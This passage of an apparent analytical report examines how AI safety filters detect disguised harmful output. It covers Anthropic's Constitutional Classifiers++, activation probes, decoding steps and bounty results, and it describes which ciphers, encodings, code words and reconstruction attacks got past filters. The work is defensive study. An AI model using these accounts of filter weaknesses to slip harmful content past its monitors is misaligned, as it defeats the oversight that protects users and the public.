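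The published version adds a small experiment with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two open filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma. In plain text, 34% of the prompts got past Llama Guard 2 and 79% got past ShieldGemma. When the researchers encoded the prompts in five simple ways, 66% to 88% got past Llama Guard 2 and 78% to 92% got past ShieldGemma, depending on the encoding. The experiment shows that these two small filters often failed to decode or flag disguised prompts. It doesn't test the theorem's assumption about computing time, because the encodings, unlike a time-lock puzzle, are easy to reverse.

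### Why the proofs don't give an error rate

A filter can make infinitely many errors and still be almost always right, because most of those errors may be on strings that no model will ever write. Amer and colleagues describe a filter based on a finite set of responses that together account for more than 99.9% of the probability in ordinary use. The filter passes the permitted responses in that set and blocks everything else, so it never lets a forbidden response through and blocks a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Such a filter exists even for an undecidable policy, although no single algorithm can build one from every possible set of responses.

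A low average error doesn't protect against attackers, who choose their prompts to find the exceptions. Let $\alpha$ be the share of uses that come from an attacker, $\sigma$ the attacker's chance of getting forbidden text past the filter, and $\lambda$ the least harm that such a success causes. The expected harm per use is then at least

$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda.$$

In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the filter missed five of the 100 harmful ones. If the attackers find a disguise that always works, the filter misses all 100, but its error rate over the million exchanges rises by less than 0.01 percentage points, so an operator who watched only that rate would probably not notice.

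None of the theorems gives a value for $\alpha$ or $\sigma$. A perfect score against one group of attackers wouldn't prove the filter is sound. For policies defined by the meaning or effect of text, Amer and colleagues recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and a stated attacker, instead of requiring that forbidden text never appear.

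## How filters are built to read disguised text

Even an imperfect filter can make text harder to disguise. Developers can train the filter on disguised text, undo the disguise before the check, or let the filter read more than the response. Each measure works against only some disguises. Anthropic combined several of them in Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues describe.

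### Training on disguised text

The most direct measure is to train the classifier on disguised text, as Anthropic did in 2025 with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. This suits disguises that a reader can undo from the response alone. To test whether the training carried over to new disguises, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes absent from the training data. Larger classifiers performed better on unfamiliar prompts than smaller ones.

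The output-only classifier did better on unfamiliar attempts than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new techniques changed the prompts, so the responses weren't necessarily of a new kind. The techniques also tended to damage the guarded model's answers, and a garbled answer probably looks suspicious. Because the classifier may partly be reacting to garbled answers, the result is weak evidence that it can read disguises it has never seen.

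A filter that blocks text because it looks strange will block a lot of harmless text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, addresses this by listing a risky and a harmless example of each kind of disguise. The harmless ones include a request to decode "Hello World" from Base64, a question about why spaces appear as %20 in web addresses, and pronunciation practice in pinyin (Chinese written in Latin letters). A guard can't tell the risky example from the harmless one by detecting the encoding, so it has to judge the content.

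More training doesn't help an output-only classifier with agreed code words.

### Decoding the text before the check

An operator can also run a program that decodes the text and passes the result to the classifier. Several recent designs do this for prompts, and the same steps would work on responses. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) searches a prompt for Base64, decodes it and marks the result as decoded. Without this step, the classifier can't detect encoded prompts effectively, because it can't easily distinguish them from harmless ones.

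The program first has to recognise the encoding. *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) uses a simple test. A text $x$ counts as possible Base64 if it has at least $N$ characters and at least a share $\delta$ of them belong to the Base64 alphabet. The classifier then receives

$$x' = \begin{cases} \text{Base64}^{-1}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ passes the test and decodes correctly} \\ x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

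The limits matter because ordinary words use the same characters. Every letter of "leeks", for example, is in the Base64 alphabet.

That design handles only Base64. *DecipherGuard* (2025) also tries Base64 first, but if that fails, it identifies the language and translates Zulu into English. For anything else, it tries alphabet shifts from 0 to 25 places until a language detector identifies the result as English. One of these shifts would turn "Tjnnfs uif mfflt" into "Simmer the leeks", giving the guard plain English to check.

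Trying 26 shifts takes almost no time, but a cipher that can replace each letter with any other has 26!, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, possible keys, too many to try one by one. A list of encodings also covers only those its developers thought of. A language model is more flexible, and Sharma and colleagues used one to turn disguised responses into plain English before grading them. A live filter could do the same, but the operator would have to pay for another model call, and the decoding model might fail on a cipher that the guarded model can use.

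Shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, can also be disguised to get past filters for AI agents. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses nine kinds of rewriting, such as replacing a variable with its value, to expose a hidden command. The program never runs the command, because that could cause the damage the filter is meant to prevent.

### Cleaning and rewriting the response

Filters can handle look-alike letters and invisible characters by normalising the text, which means replacing different ways of writing the same text with one standard form. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) applies this to a model's output. Its cleaning program uses a Unicode standard called NFC, which gives equivalent sequences of characters a single encoding. It then deletes four symbols that could carry a hidden message, along with all invisible formatting characters.

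NFC doesn't merge letters from different alphabets, so it would leave the Cyrillic letter in the earlier "leeks" example unchanged. Catching that letter requires a separate table of look-alikes. Deleting every formatting character also damages Persian spelling and many emoji, which depend on such characters.

The second tool in *STEGOGUARD-LM* is a small language model that rewrites the response in different words with the same meaning, which could destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. In the test design, each of 583 texts goes through the cleaning program once and the rewriter four times, for 2,915 outputs. The design compares treating every response with treating only those that a detector flags. The first approach also alters harmless responses, while the second works only if the detector notices the disguise.

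Neither tool does much against agreed code words. A rewriter that preserves meaning would keep the violins in the sentence, and the user could still read them as leeks.

### Refusing text that the filter can't read

When decoding fails, the system can withhold the text. *ClawGuard* (2026) describes a version of this for agents, which rates how heavily a shell command is disguised and holds commands rated medium or high until the user approves them. Approval makes sense there because the aim is to protect users from instructions that attackers plant in material the agent reads. A chatbot user who asked for a disguised response would approve it, so the chatbot's operator has to withhold it.

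A filter that refuses text it can't read blocks private ciphers without anyone having to break them. It also blocks programmers who need encoded data and people who enjoy puzzles, and if it reads Amharic badly, it would have to turn away Amharic speakers as well. The rule doesn't stop code words, metaphors or riddles, because the filter can read the words but can't detect what they stand for.

### Blocking prompts that set up a code

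If a response makes sense only together with the prompt, the filter can check the prompt for the agreed code. The input classifier of Sharma and colleagues does this, so it would block the message saying that "violins" means leeks before the model wrote anything.

The agreement doesn't have to be harmful in itself, so this measure can also stop a harmless spy game. More seriously, it can miss a reconstruction attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable only after the input classifier had run, when the model began to respond and put the pieces together in a form that resembled the ciphers the classifier had learned to block.

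### Reading the response in its conversation

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. While the model writes its response, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far, including any encoding scheme the user has set up.

Reprocessing the conversation for every batch would take a lot of computation, since inputs tend to be much longer than responses. The system instead stores its earlier calculations and processes only the new tokens.

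Cunningham and colleagues took an input classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5 and let it read the response as well, which didn't require a new training method. They dropped the output-only classifier to keep the system simple, although an operator could use both. In red teaming, the change more than halved the rate at which participants found serious vulnerabilities, but it made the safeguards more expensive.

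Having the key to a cipher is still of little use to a classifier that can't apply it.

### A cheap check that escalates

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put two exchange classifiers in sequence, an arrangement called a cascade. The second classifier reads only what the first flags. The first is about a third of the second's size and needs about a third as much computation. They fine-tuned the second from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

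Because a flag from the first classifier doesn't lead directly to a refusal, the team could set its threshold low enough to flag the great majority of attacks from earlier internal red teaming. About 10% of ordinary traffic then went to the second stage. If checking an exchange with the second classifier costs 1 unit, the first stage costs about 1/3 per exchange and the second about 1/10 on average. The first stage accounts for

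$$\frac{1/3}{1/3 + 1/10} \approx 77\%$$

of the total, which is the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second classifier, with its more efficient software, used a third of the single exchange classifier's compute by itself, so the two-stage design reduced compute by less than a further factor of two.

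In a cascade, the second classifier checks only what the first one flags, so it can't catch attacks that the first one misses. If the first classifier flags 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade catches about 93%, and a better second classifier could raise that to 98% at most.

### Reading the model's activations

The first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a probe that uses the language model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers that every layer produces as the model processes each token. The model computes them anyway to write its response, so reusing them takes almost no extra computation.

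Activations are also a promising place to look for disguised content. A model that writes a leek recipe in cipher has to work with the recipe in some form, even if the word "leeks" never appears in the text. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate the model's final output more easily than its internal representations. This is plausible, but a probe may still miss the right pattern.

Let $\psi_t$ be the activations at token $t$, joined together from all layers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

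$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t).$$

Here $W$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $z_t$ is the logit. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts a logit of 0 to a score of 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the difference in computation with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on the model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the model with 4 billion parameters as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

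### Smoothing the probe's scores

A probe that scores every token separately can jump at a single word. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over the last $M$ = 16 tokens:

$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

Suppose 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. That one token would score 0.9997 on its own and stop the response, but the average logit across all 16 is −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. The average becomes high only if the probe detects signs of harm in several nearby tokens.

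In use, the system replaces this with an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit with the previous average. The system then stores one number between tokens instead of the last 16.

### A loss that suits streaming

Like the 2025 classifier, the probe has to score unfinished text, but it is trained on labels for complete exchanges. If two training texts begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful later, an ordinary loss pushes the score for that paragraph towards 0.5.

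Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe's logit is highest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

The label $y$ and the penalty $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ mean the same as in the 2025 formula. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$, which the team set to 1, controls how much of the weight goes to the highest logits. A very low temperature would put all the weight on the highest logit, and a very high one would spread it equally across all positions.

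For example, if an exchange has four scored positions with smoothed logits of −4, −4, −4 and 4, the probe assigns a low probability of harm at the first three positions and a high probability at the last.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless | 1.02 | 4.01 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked well, since its score rose only when the harm appeared. Equal weights still penalize the low scores at the three early positions, but softmax weighting hardly does. If the exchange is harmless, the probe would have stopped a good response. Softmax weighting counts that mistake almost in full, whereas equal weights average it with three correct predictions. Softmax weighting therefore matches streaming, where a single flag ends the response even if all the earlier scores were low.

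### What the ablations found

Cunningham and colleagues tested the design on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming, all by participants whose work they had never used for training. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then removed or changed parts of the probe (an ablation):

- Without smoothing or softmax weighting, the probe let through the most attacks. Either one improved it, and the two together worked best.
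- A window of about 16 tokens gave the best results, and both shorter and much longer windows did worse.
- The new loss also outperformed the cumulative maximum that Anthropic had used in 2025, with or without the gradual transition.
- With activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Using fewer layers let more through.

The best probe missed fewer attacks than the smaller classifier from the cascade and almost matched the one based on Haiku 4.5. It was trained on a quarter of the available training data, and adding more didn't help.

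These figures may be too favourable, because the test counted an attack as blocked if the classifier raised a flag at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared. Sharma and colleagues had checked for this problem in their 2025 system and found that in 117 of 10,000 attempts, the model revealed harmful information before the output-only classifier stopped it.

### Why a probe and a classifier complement each other

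A system can combine two classifiers by averaging their logits. The benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each logit contains an error with variance $s^2$, and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the error of the average has variance

$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

With a correlation of 1, the second classifier adds nothing. With a correlation of 0, the variance falls by half.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how closely the classifiers agreed on the jailbreak attempts. They ranked the attempts by each classifier's score and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is high when two rankings agree. The two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the small external classifier. Both external classifiers are language models that read the same text, so a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. The probe was trained on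 the same kind of examples but works from the guarded model's activations.

The probe's low agreement with the classifier helps because the probe is nearly as accurate. Low agreement alone would prove little, since random scores would also have low agreement with any classifier. Combining the probe with the small classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. It also beat the pair of external classifiers, which takes more compute and improved only modestly on its members. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data it used for the comparison, which makes all the pairs look slightly better than they are. For the probe and the small classifier, equal weights worked almost as well.

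### The complete system

The final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the model writes.
2. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the response continues and no other classifier runs.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system sends the exchange to an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
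4. The system combines the two logits and bases its decision on the result:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

For example, if the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −4, the final logit is −0.15, a score of 0.46. If the classifier gives 1 instead, the final logit is 2.1 and the score is 0.89. So the classifier can largely cancel a false alarm from the probe, and a strong probe score can make up for a weak positive from the classifier. But the pair offers no protection against a disguise that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold.

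Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The table compares the four systems, with the older design's compute use set to 100.

| System | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
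|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output-only classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is that the final system uses less computation, about an eighth as much as the cascade and less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the system it described in 2025.

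Refusals fell less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table for the older design. The final system also refused more often than either of the two systems before it. The rates come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much, but nothing in the table suggests that adding the probe reduced refusals.

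### How well other probes handle disguises

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra, Mahfoud and colleagues, 2025) tests probes against ciphers more directly. The setting is a service that lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. An attacker can use the service to teach the model a cipher with harmless examples, then train it to answer harmful questions in that cipher. The researchers built several such models, some with ciphers that replaced letters and others with ciphers that hid each word in a line of poetry.

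Youstra and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt and held out some ciphers, including whole families, for the final test. The probe detected more than 99% of harmful prompts, even in ciphers it had not been trained on. It caught more harmful prompts at every false-positive rate than a strong language model told to look for hidden messages, and more than the fine-tuned model asked to check its own input.

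This is good evidence that a model's activations can reveal content that the text conceals. But the models had learned the ciphers through fine-tuning, which may leave clearer traces than a code explained in a prompt. The attackers also weren't trying to fool the probe. Youstra and colleagues found that signs of harm were spread across at least 100 independent directions in the activations, so a single probe might miss signs in directions it doesn't use.

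Google has also put probes into Gemini, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) explains. These probes read only prompts and look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts, because a simple probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A probe that averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result worked better. The researchers compared both probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier.

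| Share of attacks missed | Average over whole prompt | Highest ten-token average | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests rewritten as part of a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The better probe beat the language model on long prompts and known jailbreaks, but missed about twice as many of the gradual conversations and stories. The results for stories matter most for disguised text, because the harmful request never appears in its usual form. These results also support using both kinds of classifier. When Kramár and colleagues used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are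 wide. The researchers say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they leave probes on model outputs to future work.

Smaller studies support this. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that small probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 83% to 99% on three benchmarks, but it didn't test them against attackers. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that probes detect malicious prompts better if the system appends a request to classify the text. Even a request for "A" or "B" that didn't mention harm improved how the probes ranked prompts, and naming the criterion helped keep false positives low. The researchers haven't explained why this works, and they didn't test long conversations or records of an agent's tool use.

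A probe also needs access to the model's activations. A company that rents a model through an ordinary interface receives only text, so it must rely on the provider's probe or on a separate classifier.

### Content gathered over several sessions

To catch a recipe that a user collects across separate conversations, the operator would have to connect those conversations, for example by recording suspicious scores for each account. Kramár and colleagues mention user-level strategies as a complement to their probes but don't test any.

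False alarms also accumulate on an account's record. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and assuming independent errors, a harmless user with 1,000 exchanges has a 39% chance of at least one flag. The chance of three or more is about 1.4%, so waiting for a third flag before acting would wrong far fewer people. Chemists and security researchers would still reach three flags sooner than most users.

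Flags alone may not be enough, because the pieces of a divided request might never trigger one. The operator would have to examine an account's questions together, which means storing and analysing conversations that are harmless on their own. A user could avoid this by spreading the questions across several accounts, unless the operator can link the accounts, for example through payment details.

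## What developers' own red teaming found

Developers red team a filter, which means having people or programs attack it, to measure how hard it is to defeat. Anthropic has published several such tests since early 2025, with enough detail to check much of the arithmetic. The company also built the filters, chose the forbidden questions and decided which attacks counted as successes, so the results depend partly on its choices.

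### What counts as a bypass

A response can contain a little forbidden information or a lot, so testers need a rule for deciding when an attack has worked. Sharma and colleagues used rubric grading. A helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse, answers each forbidden question. A language model turns these answers into a rubric, a list of the key information they tend to contain. A grading model then checks how much of that information appears in the tested response.

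Anthropic paid people for successful attacks in its bounty tests, and counted a response as a bypass if it contained at least half as many rubric items as the helpful-only model's answers did on average. If the forbidden subject were leek soup, the rubric might have twelve items, such as how to clean the leeks and how long to simmer them. If the helpful-only model's answers contained ten of these on average, a response with at least five would count as a bypass. The score measures how much of the expected detail is present, so a response can earn points for familiar details and still fail as a recipe.

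A single answer is of limited use to a non-expert who needs help with every step, so the tests also count how many questions one strategy can get the model to answer. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Such an attack arguably meets their definition of a universal jailbreak, which requires success on a majority of questions. But when they report results, they look for attacks that work on all eight, so they can report no universal jailbreak even if one attack worked on seven.

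Developers can test a filter with a fixed set of prompts or with people who adapt their attacks to the defence. A fixed set is easy to run again after every change to the filter, and it gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain harmful content. But the rate depends on which prompts are in the set, and in the purple experiment, defences that looked nearly perfect failed once the attackers adapted. People who adapt provide a more realistic test, but they may send thousands of prompts before one succeeds, which makes the result hard to express as a percentage.

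### From attempts to attackers

Anthropic's best-known result is an attack success rate of 4.4% in an automated test. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Attempts at 4.4% each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 36% |
| 16 | 51% |
| 50 | 89% |
| 100 | 99% |

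So a filter that stops more than 95% of attempts might still fail against nearly nine in ten attackers who try fifty times.

Real attempts aren't independent, however. Suppose 4.4% of jailbreak techniques always work and the rest never do. A randomly chosen technique then has a 4.4% chance of success, and repeating it fifty times doesn't raise that chance. Someone who already knows which techniques work needs only one attempt.

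Most attackers probably fall between these cases. The classifier scores the same text about the same each time, so repeating a blocked prompt gains little unless the guarded model happens to respond differently. Some questions are also harder to get answered than others, and an operator may close an account after repeated flags. These factors make fifty attempts less effective than the formula implies. But attackers learn from each block and can share what works. The 89% shows that a persistent attacker can succeed despite a low success rate per attempt, though it is not a forecast.

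### The bounty on the prototype

Sharma and colleagues ran their first large test through HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. About 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. An estimated 183 of those invited were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

The participants spent two months attacking Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the prototype classifiers. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic told them how the system was built. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions it answered. For most of the program, they learned which of their answers had reached the half-detail mark and could then try once more.

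Anthropic estimated the effort from usage logs and adjusted it using the hours participants reported. The result was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's summary says "over 3,000 hours", which is close to the bottom of that range. This is sensible because people may overstate their hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model, and nine answered more than six questions. Under a stricter standard that required similar detail, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

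Many of the best reports exploited the grading instead of defeating the filter. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long responses that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of the high-scoring answers were. That makes the answers less worrying, but it also means that some of the 3,000 hours went into beating the rubric. Participants also had little reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail, because they had already earned the reward.

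The results also depended on the choice of questions. Only four reports got an answer to the hardest question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. If all ten questions had been like the easiest one, some of the same attacks might have looked universal.

The bounty shows that a very cautious filter can withstand a large effort to break it, but the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to show that a usable filter could do the same.

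Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on different versions of the system to see which part blocked attacks.

| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual safety training | about 14% |
| Claude with the input classifier | 2% |
| Claude with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The helpful-only model did not refuse requests, yet only 16% of the prompts got a passing answer from it. Sharma and colleagues think this is because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers. The useful comparison is therefore between 14% and 0.5%, a 28-fold reduction. The input classifier accounted for most of that reduction, but the output-only classifier stopped three quarters of what was left.

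The researchers also used the most successful participant's record in a simple model of harm. They assumed that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer to each step of a process, and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a ten-step process would then be $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. They suggest that the classifiers could reduce the help an attacker gets with long processes by several orders of magnitude. But the model assumes that the steps are independent and equally difficult. With a universal jailbreak, the steps aren't independent, because a strategy that works on one will probably work on the next.

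### Ten thousand prepared attacks

According to Anthropic's announcement, the company then tested the improved classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, with an automated set of 10,000 attack prompts. Against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 86% of the prompts succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them.

A program built the prompts by combining known jailbreaks, attacks Anthropic had found internally, and text changes such as ciphers and translations. The team then discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful response from a helpful-only model. This selection probably explains much of the difference between the 86% for unguarded Claude here and the 14% for the bounty prompts, although the questions, the pass mark and the version of Claude also differed.

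The threshold for counting a response as harmful was also lower than in the bounty. A response only had to cover a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers and at least two distinct harmful topics. The grader received disguised responses in decoded form, so harmful answers written in cipher still counted.

With 10,000 prompts, chance would move the 4.4% by only about 0.4 percentage points either way, but that margin applies only to the kinds of prompts the program could compose. The result may also make the classifiers look slightly better than they are, since Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds based on how many attacks the classifiers caught in the team's own jailbreak dataset.

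No single way of transforming the text got answers to all ten questions. The team took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks, but people soon found one.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. In the results chart, 339 is the number of people who passed the first level, so the total seems to leave out anyone who gave up before that.

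Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline, because that participant had to feed the model parts of the answer to the last question and change the jailbreak significantly for some others. The remaining two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

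The success rate depends heavily on the unit of counting. The four complete successes amount to one for every 75,000 chat interactions, but one for every 85 participants. Even the second figure may understate the operator's risk, since one person with a universal jailbreak can publish it.

Disguised text was central to the successful attacks. Anthropic lists ciphers and encodings that got past the output classifier, and innocent words substituted for harmful ones. It also lists role-play and prompt injection, in which attackers present text as instructions that the model should follow. Disguises such as encoding and word substitution later led Anthropic to adopt exchange classifiers.

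The automated grader made some mistakes, but they barely affected the outcome. It refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic found that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of all verdicts. Anthropic also regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven levels but not the eighth.

Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants could learn from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and update the filter. These are fair points, but a real attacker can also take longer than a week and may have a stronger motive than a $20,000 prize.

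The total effort was similar to that of the earlier bounty, which found no universal jailbreak. The difference in results doesn't show that the newer classifiers were weaker, because the questions and participants had changed, and with so few successes, luck could also explain it.

### Four systems compared

The tests that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 offer the best chance to compare designs. The researchers ran a bounty with eight forbidden questions on each of the four systems described earlier, from the separate input and output-only classifiers to the final combination with a probe.

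| System | Guarded model | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output-only classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

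The four complete attacks on the oldest system took an average of 27 hours to find, by the finders' own account. The one complete attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work.

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. No universal jailbreak was found for the final system either, but that result comes from about a third as many queries, and better-equipped attackers might overturn it in the same way.

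### How much the counts can show

The number of vulnerabilities per query falls from the oldest system to the final one, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust. But a rate based on one or two discoveries is very uncertain. If participants find vulnerabilities independently and at a constant rate, the number $X$ that they find follows a Poisson distribution:

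$$P(X = k) = \frac{e^{-m} m^k}{k!},$$

where $m$ is the number expected for that many queries. A 95% interval contains the values of $m$ that would make neither so high a count nor so low a count very unlikely (a chance below 2.5%). For the final system, with one discovery, the upper end solves $e^{-m}(1+m) = 0.025$, which gives $m \approx 5.57$. The lower end solves $1 - e^{-m} = 0.025$, which gives $m \approx 0.025$. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives between 0.1 and 28 vulnerabilities per million.

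| System | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output-only classifiers | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| One exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. The final system could be far better than the oldest one, or no better at all.

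Two rates can differ even if their intervals overlap, so it helps to compare the oldest and final systems directly. Participants found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and 22% of the queries to the two went to the final one. If both were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22% chance of turning up in the final system. Participants would then have found one or none there about 15% of the time, so luck could explain the difference.

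Pooling the three newer systems, which all read the response together with its conversation, makes the evidence somewhat stronger. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in favour of the newer systems would appear between 4% and 5% of the time. This modestly supports the idea that reading the conversation helps.

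The absence of complete attacks on the final system is weaker evidence. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, which had 4 complete attacks in 695,000 queries, participants would have found an average of about 1.1 in 198,000 queries, and they would have found none about 32% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, 30 hours. But that system had only one discovery, so its minimum is just the time that discovery took. The fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single one, even if the two systems are equally hard to break. For the cascade, the average over five discoveries was 33 hours.

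The calculations also assume that discoveries are independent. If one participant finds several related vulnerabilities, or several people start from the same published trick, the true intervals are wider. Queries are not independent attempts either. The final system received about 114 queries per hour of estimated work, so many were probably small variations on one idea.

The bounties also changed. Before testing the cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions with their rubrics, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have made attackers more effective, which counts in favour of the later systems. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, which could have led people to report fewer partial successes.

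The guarded models also differed. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much when comparing the first two systems, because earlier results suggested that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But a stronger model can write more accurate answers in cipher, so it may give attackers more chances to reach the pass mark.

The newer designs may still be better. Combining a probe with a classifier also did better in the tests with thousands of saved attacks, described earlier. But the bounty results aren't enough to rank the four systems or to say how many times safer the final one is than the first.

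### Cyberattacks and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic released a new model as both Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards removed for selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both versions describes a cyberattack filter that follows the probe-and-classifier design of Constitutional Classifiers++. After a block, most of Anthropic's products send the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

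The filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do a good deal of work first. The test also doesn't include attempts to disguise the task.

For its red teaming, Anthropic wrote a series of realistic attack tasks that older Claude models could usually complete. A failure would then more likely reflect the safeguards than a lack of ability. Gray Swan, a security company, ran two bounties with Anthropic using such tasks:

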